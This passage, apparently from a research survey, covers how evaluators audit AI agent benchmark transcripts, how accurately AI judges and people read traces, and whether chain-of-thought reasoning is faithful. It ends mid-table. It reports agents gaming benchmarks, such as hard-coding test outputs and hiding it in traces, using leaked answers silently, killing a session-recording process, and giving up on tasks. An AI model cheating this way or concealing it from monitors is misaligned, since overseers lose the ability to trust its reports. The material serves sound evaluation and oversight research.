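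Mohl and colleagues compare their work with two wider audits. In Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI auditor examined 168 benchmarks, and on a subset it found more major problems when it had transcripts as well as the benchmark's code and documents. With one particular model, a second tool, BenchGuard, detected 83.3% of the known flaws in ScienceAgentBench without transcripts and 91.7% with them. Those percentages would fit a list of only twelve flaws, with ten found without transcripts and eleven with them. On BIXBench, where BenchGuard had only summaries of the transcripts, the improvement was inconsistent. Mohl and colleagues infer that the detail in full transcripts matters. That is plausible, and relevant to anyone who receives summaries, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

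### One question followed through the procedures

Two sets of guidelines describe how to conduct large studies of evaluation logs. Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps and illustrate them with refusals in hacking exercises. Kirgis and colleagues give four principles, which work as conditions on the same steps. An evaluator could use these guidelines to check whether refusals lowered a model's score.

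1. **Define the purpose.** Dubois and colleagues had unexpectedly low scores on Cybench and wanted to know whether they could trust them. The first principle of Kirgis and colleagues is to decide which inference the analysis will test: from the score to ability, from ability to usefulness in the real world, or from ability to safe use. The refusal question concerns the first. This choice determines which errors matter. A search for agents that delete databases must above all not miss a case, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms. To estimate an effect on scores, the evaluator has to keep both kinds of error low.
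2. **Prepare a database.** The evaluator collects the logs, puts them in a common format and removes unusable runs. The second principle belongs to this step: the logs must contain everything that the question requires. For refusals, that means the full instructions, the whole run and the score. Depending on how the harness records a run that the model ends abruptly, a filter for incomplete runs could remove some of the refusals themselves.
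3. **Explore the logs.** Someone reads transcripts by hand, choosing both passes and failures, runs that hit a limit, and successes after suspiciously few steps. Dubois and colleagues saw agents decline key steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway.
4. **Refine the question.** "Can the results be trusted?" becomes "Did refusals cause the failures?", with signs that a reader can look for, such as an explicit apology or a drift into unrelated activity.
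5. **Develop a scanner.** The rubric had four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal, and persistent refusal without any attempt. The scanner read whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later. A trial on ten transcripts, then twenty, showed that the judge sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise when it should have been grading it.
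6. **Validate the scanner.** The third principle requires a comparison with human labels on transcripts that played no part in writing the rubric. Dubois and colleagues used 400 labelled samples and report an F1 score of 0.998 for telling refusals from non-refusals. They then widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that give up and call the task unsolvable, and compared the new version with the same validation set, so the second comparison doesn't meet the condition. Their account also names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.
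7. **Use the results.** Dubois and colleagues chart the number of refusals for each model and leave the effect on scores for further analysis. The fourth principle of Kirgis and colleagues describes that analysis. The evaluator first counts refusals among passes and among failures, then compares success rates with and without refusals while allowing for differences between tasks and models, and makes no causal claim without an experiment.

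An invented example shows why the last step is difficult. A model attempts 40 tasks ten times each. It refuses outright in 60 of the 400 runs and passes none of those 60.

| Tasks | Runs with a refusal | Passes among the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easier tasks | 10 of 200 | 114 of 190 (60%) |
| 20 harder tasks | 50 of 200 | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| All 40 | 60 of 400 | 129 of 340 (38%) |

The reported score is 129 out of 400, or 32%. If the 60 refused runs had passed at the success rates for each group, they would have added 6 + 5 = 11 passes, for a score of 35%. This is lower than the model's 38% success rate in the other runs because most refusals were on harder tasks, where the model rarely succeeds.

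Even that figure assumes that the refused runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. The model may have refused because it was stuck, which is more likely under the widened definition of indirect refusal because it includes agents that declare a task unsolvable. If the model was stuck in all 60 refused runs, it would still have scored 32% had it not refused. To test this, the evaluator could randomly assign new runs to the original prompt or to one that makes refusals rarer. Dubois and colleagues suggest, among other options, rerunning only the refused runs. That would be a weaker test, because a second chance at those tasks could raise the score even with the same prompt.

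### When someone else designed the logging

A verifier can define a purpose, refine a question and write a scanner without anyone's help, but depends on the developer for a complete database. If the developer dropped incomplete runs or left out the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the task), the verifier can't add them. A refusal, for example, means something different if the system prompt told the model to decline hacking requests.

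Some gaps in the logs are easy to mistake for agent behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues found that when a model's provider limits the number of requests, some agents fail silently and the harness records a wrong answer. In a log without error codes, such a run could look like an agent that gave up. The same model name can also cover different versions. Together AI, a company that serves open models, began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the new version was released, so a rise in refusals between two dates might reflect a change of model. OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers, could by default send successive calls to copies of a model compressed to different degrees.

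Exploration is limited if the developer chooses the transcripts, because the verifier can't search for unusual ones. Validation is harder when the delivered set contains few refusals. Dubois and colleagues advise collecting more data or constructing artificial examples, but a verifier without access to the model can only construct examples. Human reviewers may also need the benchmark's code and answer key to decide what counts as a flaw. At the last step, the verifier cannot run the experiment. It can count the refusals and compare success rates, but any estimate of their effect on the score depends on an assumption like those in the example.

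### A headline that depends on one label

METR made three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon that differ only in how it treated the model's cheating attempts. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted them as failures, about 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, although it may never have tried. Counting it as a success treats any route to the answer as acceptable. Leaving it out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those attempts as on the others. If the model cheats mainly when honest work is going badly, leaving out those attempts removes likely failures and makes the estimate too high. Kirgis and colleagues also left out data when they removed the flawed τ-Bench tasks, but their reason did not depend on the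 agent's conduct, since the tasks were defective whichever agent attempted them.

A verifier who receives only pass marks can calculate only the highest of METR's three figures. The other two require the transcripts, or at least the cheating labels and some reason to trust them.

### Whether log analysis is necessary

Kirgis and colleagues argue that no evaluation of agents is credible without log analysis, and they answer three objections. The first is that the real remedy is better benchmarks, since nobody would need to read the logs if the tasks and graders were sound. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks grow longer and agents more capable.

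The evidence is more mixed than the reply suggests. Kapoor and colleagues write that only log analysis could have revealed the test tasks in the τ-Bench scaffold's examples, which they discovered after spending about $1,000 on the runs. But the examples were in a file in the official repository, and a simple comparison with the test set would have exposed the overlap. Many of the contradictions between answer key and policy could also have been found before any agent ran. The logs helped the researchers see where to look, which is very useful in practice, but flaws of this kind can be found without them. Logs matter more when the flaw depends on what an agent tries, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the fix in the version history, even though SWE-bench Verified was already a carefully selected set of tasks.

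A second objection is that only outcomes matter. An agent that finds an unexpected shortcut has shown a capability, and separate tests can look for dangerous behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues respond that a benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change to its scaffold or environment. In their example from τ-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass∧5 scores, but on 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them. Still, which successes count depends on the purpose. Someone estimating the damage an agent could do in a real attack has reason to count a flag copied from a blog, because a real attacker can read blogs too, but someone measuring the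 agent's skill at finding new weaknesses should exclude it.

The remaining objection is that an AI judge with an elaborate rubric needs an evaluation of its own, that evaluation may need another, and the money might be better spent on more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. They claim only that imperfect analysis provides a useful signal at a reasonable cost.

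That seems right for narrow, visible targets such as a copied patch, but less convincing for judgements that depend on what a benchmark's designers intended. Mohl and colleagues' scanners did badly on such judgements, and their human reviewers sometimes disagreed about them. Human labels are supposed to stop the regress, but they do so only as far as people can agree. Controlled tests are needed to measure how often judges and people misread transcripts.

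### Causes, and behaviour that leaves no trace

Logs record what happened in a run, but not what would have happened if one thing had been different. Kapoor and colleagues found that CORE-Bench agents that recovered from a failed search for a file succeeded in 28.8% of runs, compared with 9.7% for the rest. Recovery may have helped them, or the files may have been easier to find in the easier tasks. Some apparent causes of failure disappear once successful runs are included. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, 97.7% of failed runs contained a tool error, but so did every successful run.

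To establish what caused a failure, researchers would have to save the state of the agent and its environment at the moment it occurred, correct the error and let the run continue. Kapoor and colleagues describe this experiment but could not afford it. They also note that correcting one failure might expose another.

The other limit is that a transcript may contain no sign of what the reader is looking for. A scanner that reads only transcripts can't detect a fault in the scoring code that never shows up in the run, or a loophole that no agent has tried. A benchmark with loopholes will therefore look sound if the agent is honest, so Mohl and colleagues suggest using agents designed to exploit them.

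The researchers tested this directly during development. They altered some tasks so that the model had the correct solution from the start, then looked for signs of it in the transcripts. When they instructed the model to reveal its access, for example by announcing it, the scanners almost always flagged the run. Without such an instruction, the transcripts rarely showed clearly that the model had the solution. Often the model worked the problem out for itself, and sometimes it failed. But a model that used the solution without saying so could write much the same transcript as one that ignored it, so a verifier who reads only the transcript cannot tell them apart.

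## Tests of how accurately people and AI judges read traces

A verifier may miss or misread the evidence they need even when the transcript contains it. To measure how often that happens, researchers need transcripts that they already know how to interpret correctly. Some delete a sentence from a reasoning trace and see what the model writes without it. Others insert an error into a successful run, or have several people label the same runs and compare the labels.

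### Which steps of a reasoning trace mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences of a trace influenced a later one. They used 30 traces that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote while solving 15 school maths problems. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again, with randomness switched off. If the new version differed in meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the target.

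Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to the target and offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced it. As a hint, the readers also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence. The readers averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reader scored 48%. People who had studied science or engineering, used AI often or spent longer on a question did no better. The most popular answer was right on only 40% of the questions.

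One question shows why the task is hard. In a problem about someone who runs 60-metre sprints, the target sentence says that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that influenced it was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. The earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres is a natural choice, but the model doesn't need it because the number is also in the problem.

As the example shows, the test concerns only the wording of a single sentence, and a deletion that changed that sentence may have left the answer the same. Someone who fails this test may still be able to see that an agent copied a fix from the web. The result is evidence against a narrower but common kind of claim, that the model did one thing because of a particular earlier thought. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's, which is worse than guessing.

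*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how each step in a trace affected the final answer. The researchers had the model continue 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, two self-checks read almost alike, but one had no effect and the other uncovered a sign error, raising the probability from about 52% to 94%. In the main test data, about 2% of steps were consequential.

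The readers in this study were AI judges. Fifty continuations give a noisy estimate, so even a perfect reader could not match the labels exactly. Du and colleagues therefore calculated the best attainable score, and the best judge that worked from a prompt alone scored only one-ninth to one-sixth of that. Du and colleagues then trained judges on the measured values. Among the 0.5% of steps that these judges ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8–16% were consequential in traces that ended in a right one. Traces with wrong answers may be easier to judge because the model often produces the wrong answer abruptly at the end. A small Qwen model wrote the traces. All the judges were Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might do better.

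The two studies also define importance differently. Du and colleagues don't count a calculation as consequential if the model would almost certainly have made it anyway, even when the answer requires it. Someone who calls a step decisive therefore has to say what they think would have happened otherwise.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An incident investigator usually wants to know where a run went wrong. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, labelled with the agent and step responsible for the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares the published scores with rules that ignore the text and always name the same position.

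| Who&When runs | Original study, 2025 | Best score from 2026 | Best rule that ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 from automatically generated systems | 25.5% | 51.6% | 15.9% (always the first step) |
| 58 from hand-built systems | 8.8% | 29.1% | 12% (always the last step) |

The 29.1% comes from *FALAT* (2026), which adds a structured search to the language model, and the other figures come from Naagarajan and Streif. Methods have improved, but those in the original study did worse on the hand-built systems than a rule applied without reading the traces.

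A rule that always names the last step was also right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of failed runs from τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark. Most of these agents had given up while the task was still achievable, so no single step had ruined the run. By convention, the failure is then labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to look for a step after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal, and found one in only 66 of them. On failures with such a step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

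A judge can also score poorly because it defines the decisive step differently from the labellers. On airline tasks, a judge based on Mistral-24B picked the labelled step in 41% of one agent's failures and 5% of another's. Naagarajan and Streif then told it that, when an agent gives up, the decisive step is the point where it gives up. Its accuracy rose to 85% for the first agent and 31% for the second, so many of its earlier errors came from using a different definition, not from misreading the runs.

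Many runs also contain several errors. TRAIL, another benchmark, has 841 labelled errors in 148 traces, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). Its location score is the share of the judge's reported errors that match a labelled one. A judge that reported one obvious error and missed five others would therefore get a perfect location score.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test called Traverse. It has 1,423 runs from software engineering, computer use and science, and the task is to find the first mistake in each run, if there is one. A decision counts as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any solution. Two people labelled each run independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was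 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. First mistakes occur at widely varying points in the runs, so guessing by position doesn't work.

Six AI judges took the test, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best scores were 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use. Every judge was biased even on the easier question of whether a run had failed. Some flagged sound runs, and others missed failures. A model with only 4 billion parameters that Rahman and colleagues trained on such labels located mistakes better than the large judges. General ability is therefore not the only obstacle, and part of the difficulty may be learning what the labellers count as a mistake. About 43% of the failed runs in their wider collection had no single turning point, so the question of where a run went wrong doesn't always have an answer.

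Who&When Pro was built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). The cause of each failure is therefore known without relying on people's judgement, although inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make by themselves. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

Scores also depend on how close an answer must be to the labelled step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) counts an answer as right if it names that step or one of the three before it, so a random guess in a ten-step run could be right up to 40% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.0% by this rule on Who&When's automatically generated systems and 32.8% on the hand-built ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, none of the seven models scored above 26%.

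These results give a verifier reason to treat an AI judge's account of where a run went wrong as a lead to check. They are weaker evidence about whether a judge can find a specific, visible act, such as opening a file that contains the answers. Naagarajan and Streif report, from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) and a similar benchmark, that access to the whole run can change a judge's accuracy, so accuracy figures from complete transcripts may not apply when a verifier has only excerpts.

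### Length, position and wording

The judges in Rahman and colleagues' test became less accurate as runs grew longer. *CodeTracer* (2026) found a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The model's F1 score for finding faulty steps fell from 17.7% on easy runs to 13.2% on hard ones, which took more than twice as many tokens to process. Difficulty and length rose together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

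A judge can also appear to recognise failure when it is only reacting to length, because failed runs are often longer than successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif ranked τ-Bench runs by length alone. A randomly chosen failed run ranked above a randomly chosen success 74% of the time on airline tasks, but 46% of the time on retail tasks, slightly below chance. A judge's score means little without a simple baseline like this one on the same tasks.

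When a judge compares two transcripts, their order can affect which one it prefers, according to Dubois and colleagues. The evaluator can swap the order and see whether the verdict changes. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting transcripts into smaller pieces, though that can remove context the judge needs. They also warn that judges can favour longer outputs and text from their own or similar models. A developer that uses its own model to grade its own agent should therefore check the grades against another judge or against people.

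There is less direct evidence on persuasive wording. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, nothing was wrong with the final step taken by itself. In τ-Bench, success depends on the state of a database, and an agent that gave up may end with as polite a message as one that succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif cite a study by Advani in which five AI judges with five prompting strategies tried to recognise failures on a later version of τ-Bench. No combination of judge and strategy scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

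Naagarajan and Streif also tested a detector that compares the text of a run with the text of successful runs. Its score fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when they changed the model that played the customer but kept the agent's settings the same, so the detector was evidently sensitive to style. But neither result shows how much a confident tone sways a judge, because nobody rewrote the agent's words while keeping its actions fixed. A verifier can test this on its own judge by deleting the agent's closing message, or replacing it with a neutral one, and grading the transcript again.

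### From flags to a rate

Suppose an AI judge reads 1,000 transcripts and flags 50 for cheating. Three measures help to interpret that number:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the judge flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of other transcripts that it leaves unflagged.
- *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right.

A judge can have high accuracy and still be useless if most runs have the same outcome. In Naagarajan and Streif's main test, 596 of 660 runs had failed, and the Mistral judge called 99% of the runs failures. About 90% of its verdicts must have been right, but it recognised few of the successful runs.

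Higher sensitivity usually comes with lower specificity. In Mohl and colleagues' search for transcripts in which the agent had access to the answer, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.42 and 0.95. Counting a flag from either model raised sensitivity to 0.75 and lowered specificity to 0.80.

Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is, because false alarms make up more of the flags when true cases are rarer. Naagarajan and Streif set their best detector of failed runs so that it wrongly flagged 10% of good runs. Its precision was then 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

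To get from flags to a rate, let π be the true share of cases, *p* the share of transcripts that the judge flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The flags consist of detected cases and false alarms:

*p* = π × *Se* + (1 − π) × (1 − *Sp*).

Collecting the terms with π gives *p* = π(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + 1 − *Sp*, and therefore

π = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the 50 flags give π = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. The expected numbers are:

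| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 20.7 | 2.3 | 23 |
| No cheating | 29.3 | 947.7 | 977 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

There are about 23 true cases, fewer than half the number of flags, and about 41% of the flags are correct. If the judge had flagged fewer than 30 transcripts, the formula would give a negative number, which would mean only that false alarms could account for all the flags.

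The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on these transcripts as on those used to measure its sensitivity and specificity. This assumption is often wrong. Mohl and colleagues' scanners flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, as a possible case of access to the answer, probably because the task involves hunting for hidden information. A specificity measured on ordinary programming tasks would have been badly wrong for CVE-Bench. If a developer reports its judge's accuracy, the verifier should ask which transcripts it was measured on.

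### Uncertainty in the validation labels

The example treated sensitivity and specificity as known, but evaluators estimate them from transcripts that people have labelled. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged three of 100 transcripts that people had labelled as free of cheating. With a different 100, it could easily have flagged one or five. One wrong flag would give a specificity of 0.99 and raise the estimate from 23 cases to 45. Five would give a specificity of 0.95 and lower the estimate to zero, because the 50 false alarms expected in 1,000 transcripts would account for every flag.

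A standard approximation combines these sources of error. For *n* transcripts, with *m*₁ labelled cases and *m*₀ labelled non-cases, the variance of the estimate is roughly

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + π²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − π)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

Applied to the example, with the 1,000 transcripts treated as a sample of the agent's runs, it gives these 95% intervals:

| Labels behind the judge's error rates | True cases per 1,000 runs |
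|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 7 to 39 |
| 100 cases and 1,000 non-cases | 3 to 43 |
| 100 cases and 100 non-cases | 0 to 64 |

With only 100 labelled non-cases, the verifier can't rule out that every flag is a false alarm. Labelling more non-cases would help most here because the behaviour is rare, so a small error in the estimated specificity greatly changes the estimated number of false alarms.

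Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it requires confirmed cases. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 cases would be enough for a usable estimate, but if 10% of transcripts were cases, finding that many would mean reading about 1,000 by hand. If only 2.3% were cases, it would take more than 4,000. They found it hard to reach 100 even with the extra flagged transcripts in their sample. They estimated GPT-5.4's sensitivity in detecting broken tools at 0.74, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

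An evaluator who labels only flagged transcripts learns the judge's precision but not how many cases it missed. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reviewing unflagged transcripts too. They also advise hiding the judge's verdicts from the labellers. Human labels can still be wrong, and if the labellers and the judge tend to miss the same cases, the rate corrected with those labels will be too low.

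### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

A verifier can avoid borrowing error rates from other transcripts by labelling a random sample of the ones in question. Statisticians call one general method for this *prediction-powered inference*. It starts from the judge's average over all the transcripts and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the sample:

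estimate = average of judge's verdicts + average of (human label − judge's verdict).

A verdict or label counts as 1 for cheating and 0 otherwise. Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 transcripts and find that the judge flagged ten of those 200, six of them wrongly, and missed no cases. The average difference, label minus verdict, is −6/200, or −3 percentage points, so the estimate is 5% − 3% = 2%. If the 200 are chosen at random, the estimate is correct on average even with a poor judge, but it is less precise.

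In this example, adding the judge widens the margin of error from 1.9 percentage points either way, using the 200 human labels alone, to about 2.7, because the judge makes more mistakes than there are true cases. If the behaviour occurred in 30% of runs and the judge were wrong on 5% of all runs, adding the judge would reduce the margin from about 6 points to about 4. More refined versions of the method give the judge's verdicts less weight when they agree poorly with the human labels.

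For rare behaviour, it makes more sense to use the same 200 labels on all 50 flagged transcripts and a random 150 of the other 950. Reading the flagged transcripts would confirm about 21 cases. If none of the 150 were cases, we could be 95% confident that at most about 2% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 19, were cases. The total would then be between about 21 and 40.

### When a few confirmed examples are enough

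One confirmed case refutes a claim that something never happens, no matter how many other cases the judge misses. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent killed the process recording its own session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

Low precision matters little in a search for such cases. In the worked example, a person would find about 21 cases by reading the 50 flagged transcripts, but probably only one by reading 50 random transcripts.

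A verifier needs a calibrated rate to judge claims about how often something happens or whether one agent does it more than another. Raw counts can be especially misleading in comparisons. If a new version of the agent drew 30 flags in 1,000 runs instead of 50, cheating would appear to have fallen by 40%. With the same judge, the corrected estimate would fall from 23 cases to zero, but both estimates would be so uncertain that the true rate might not have changed.

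## What it means for stated reasoning to be faithful

The verifier still needs to know whether the stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility, which is how convincing they find the explanation. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's real reasons.

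### Correct, plausible, faithful and useful

A verifier also has to ask whether the reasoning is correct, and whether it helps to predict something about the model's behaviour. None of these four properties guarantees the others:

- A trace can be correct without being faithful. The deduction about leap years may be valid even though the model had memorised the fix for the date program.
- A trace can be plausible without being correct. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe a model that claimed a null character inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. Three AI judges accepted this. Two human reviewers rejected it, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.
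- A trace can be faithful without being correct. If a model writes 17 + 8 = 24 and really does use 24 from then on, the trace accurately shows where its wrong answer came from.
- An explanation can be useful for prediction without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to distrust, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the model reached them.

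Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation loses information by simplifying. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input than reject it after one counterexample.

### Three tests of the path from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide a run into a prompt *P*, a chain of thought *C* and an answer *A*. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer travels along the path *P* → *C* → *A*. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut, *P* → *A*, and affects the answer without passing through the written text. They derive three requirements from this picture:

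- *Sufficiency*: the trace determines the answer. The entropy H(*A* | *C*), which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the trace, is low.
- *Completeness*: for someone who knows the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer. In symbols, I(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity*: the model uses the trace, so changing the trace changes the answer.

Suppose a set of prompts asks a model which of 51, 57, 59 and 63 is prime, and half of them add a hint that a professor favours 57. The correct answer is 59, since 57 is 3 × 19. The model writes the same trace in both cases: "51 and 63 are multiples of 3, which leaves 57 and 59." It then answers 59 without the hint and 57 with it.

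Someone who sees only this trace has to guess between two equally likely answers, an uncertainty of one bit, so the trace is not sufficient. It is not complete either, because seeing the prompt as well would remove all of that uncertainty. An experimenter could test necessity by adding "57 is 3 × 19" to the trace. If the model still answers 57, it isn't using the trace to choose between the two numbers.

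Now suppose the model ends its trace with "57 has no factors, so the answer is 57" when it sees the hint, and "so the answer is 59" when it doesn't. Suppose also that correcting the claim about 57 changes its answer to 59.

| Test | Trace that leaves two numbers open | Trace that ends in an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Fails, with one bit of uncertainty left | Passes |
| Completeness | Fails, because the hint supplies that bit | Passes |
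| Necessity | Fails if the model ignores the correction | Passes |

The second trace passes all three tests, yet it never mentions the professor, who is the reason the model chose 57. The hint changed what the model wrote, so it did influence the answer through the trace. The completeness test does little to rule out this kind of omission. I(*P*; *A* | *C*) equals H(*A* | *C*) − H(*A* | *P*, *C*), so it can never exceed H(*A* | *C*). If the trace settles the answer, H(*A* | *C*) is zero, and the trace automatically counts as complete.

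Whether such a trace is faithful depends partly on the definition of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. But a verifier who wants to know whether the professor influenced the answer has a problem under either definition.

### How well the tests work as measurements

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate reference model and calculating how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two properties they try two approaches. One blocks the model's access to the prompt, or to the trace, while it writes the answer, and records how much the probabilities of the possible answers shift. The other estimates how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token. If *g*ₜ is that sensitivity for token *t*, the prompt's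 share is

(sum of *g*ₜ over the prompt) / (sum of *g*ₜ over prompt, trace and answer).

A large share for the prompt suggests a shortcut, and a large share for the trace suggests that the model used its reasoning.

To check the measures, they compared two open models on hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four AI judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the necessity measure that blocks access to the trace wrongly ranked DeepSeek higher.

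This is weak support, because with only two models to rank, a measure that ordered them at random would be right half the time. The check also treats mentioning the hint as the standard of faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

The same researchers found that training affects how much a model discloses in its trace. They rewarded models for repairing programs to pass a set of visible tests, and the models learned to hard-code the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the models almost never mentioned this in their traces. When the researchers let only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to each weight update, the models still cheated but disclosed it much more often. So a verifier who doesn't know how a developer trained a model can't assume the model didn't cheat just because its trace doesn't mention cheating.

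The sensitivity measures require the model's weights. A verifier who has only the text can run some of the other tests with an open model as a stand-in, but Jia and colleagues warn that the necessity result then mostly reflects whether the stand-in needs the trace. If the stand-in can solve the problem from the prompt alone, the trace will look unnecessary even if the original model relied on it.

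### Why a consistent trace is weak evidence

Sufficiency and completeness are observational, meaning that in principle someone could estimate them from enough records. Necessity is interventional, because somebody has to change the trace and see what happens. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built a small experiment that shows why this matters. They trained tiny models on chains such as

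2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The middle expression is the model's reasoning. Under an observational definition, the reasoning is faithful if the middle expression and the answer are both right. (This mixes faithfulness with correctness, since a model that makes a mistake and follows it counts as unfaithful.)

For the interventional definition, the researchers replace the 18 with a random number, say 50. A model that works step by step then answers 50 − 19 = 31, while a model that skips the step and calculates from the original expression still answers 96. Before the replacement, both models produce the same chain, so a reader can't tell whether the model used the middle step or wrote it to justify an answer it reached another way.

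Models trained on error-free chains learned to work step by step, even though skipping the middle step would have fit the data equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, because the step-by-step rule needs one operation and the shortcut needs two. When they corrupted enough of the middle expressions in the training data, the models learned to ignore those expressions. With errors in 1% of prompts and 10% of middle expressions, a single model went from using the middle step to skipping it as training continued. These thresholds probably don't carry over to commercial models, which are much larger and also go through reinforcement learning, which the experiment didn't include.

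Inconsistent traces can be more informative than consistent ones. If a model writes "50 − 19" by mistake and still answers 96, it probably didn't use the written step, although it might have corrected the mistake without writing that down. Wang and colleagues count such cases, and a verifier can look for them in ordinary logs.

Comparing related runs also helps. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that a model that adapts its answers to the user's opinions may look reasonable in every conversation. The problem appears only when someone compares the answers it gives to users with different opinions.

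### Tasks that the model can't solve without its reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that some traces must contain real information, whatever their style, because of the design of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. To produce a token, a transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only as a written token, which the model reads on its next pass. A calculation with too many successive steps for one pass therefore has to go through the text at some point.

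Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, provide a test of this argument, using artificial school maths problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. They trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations. One model learned from correct traces, another from traces that belonged to unrelated problems, and another from answers alone. In a further version, they scrambled the words in roughly the first 30% of each trace's sentences. These are the percentages of correct answers:

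| Operations | Correct traces | Unrelated traces | No trace | Partly scrambled traces |
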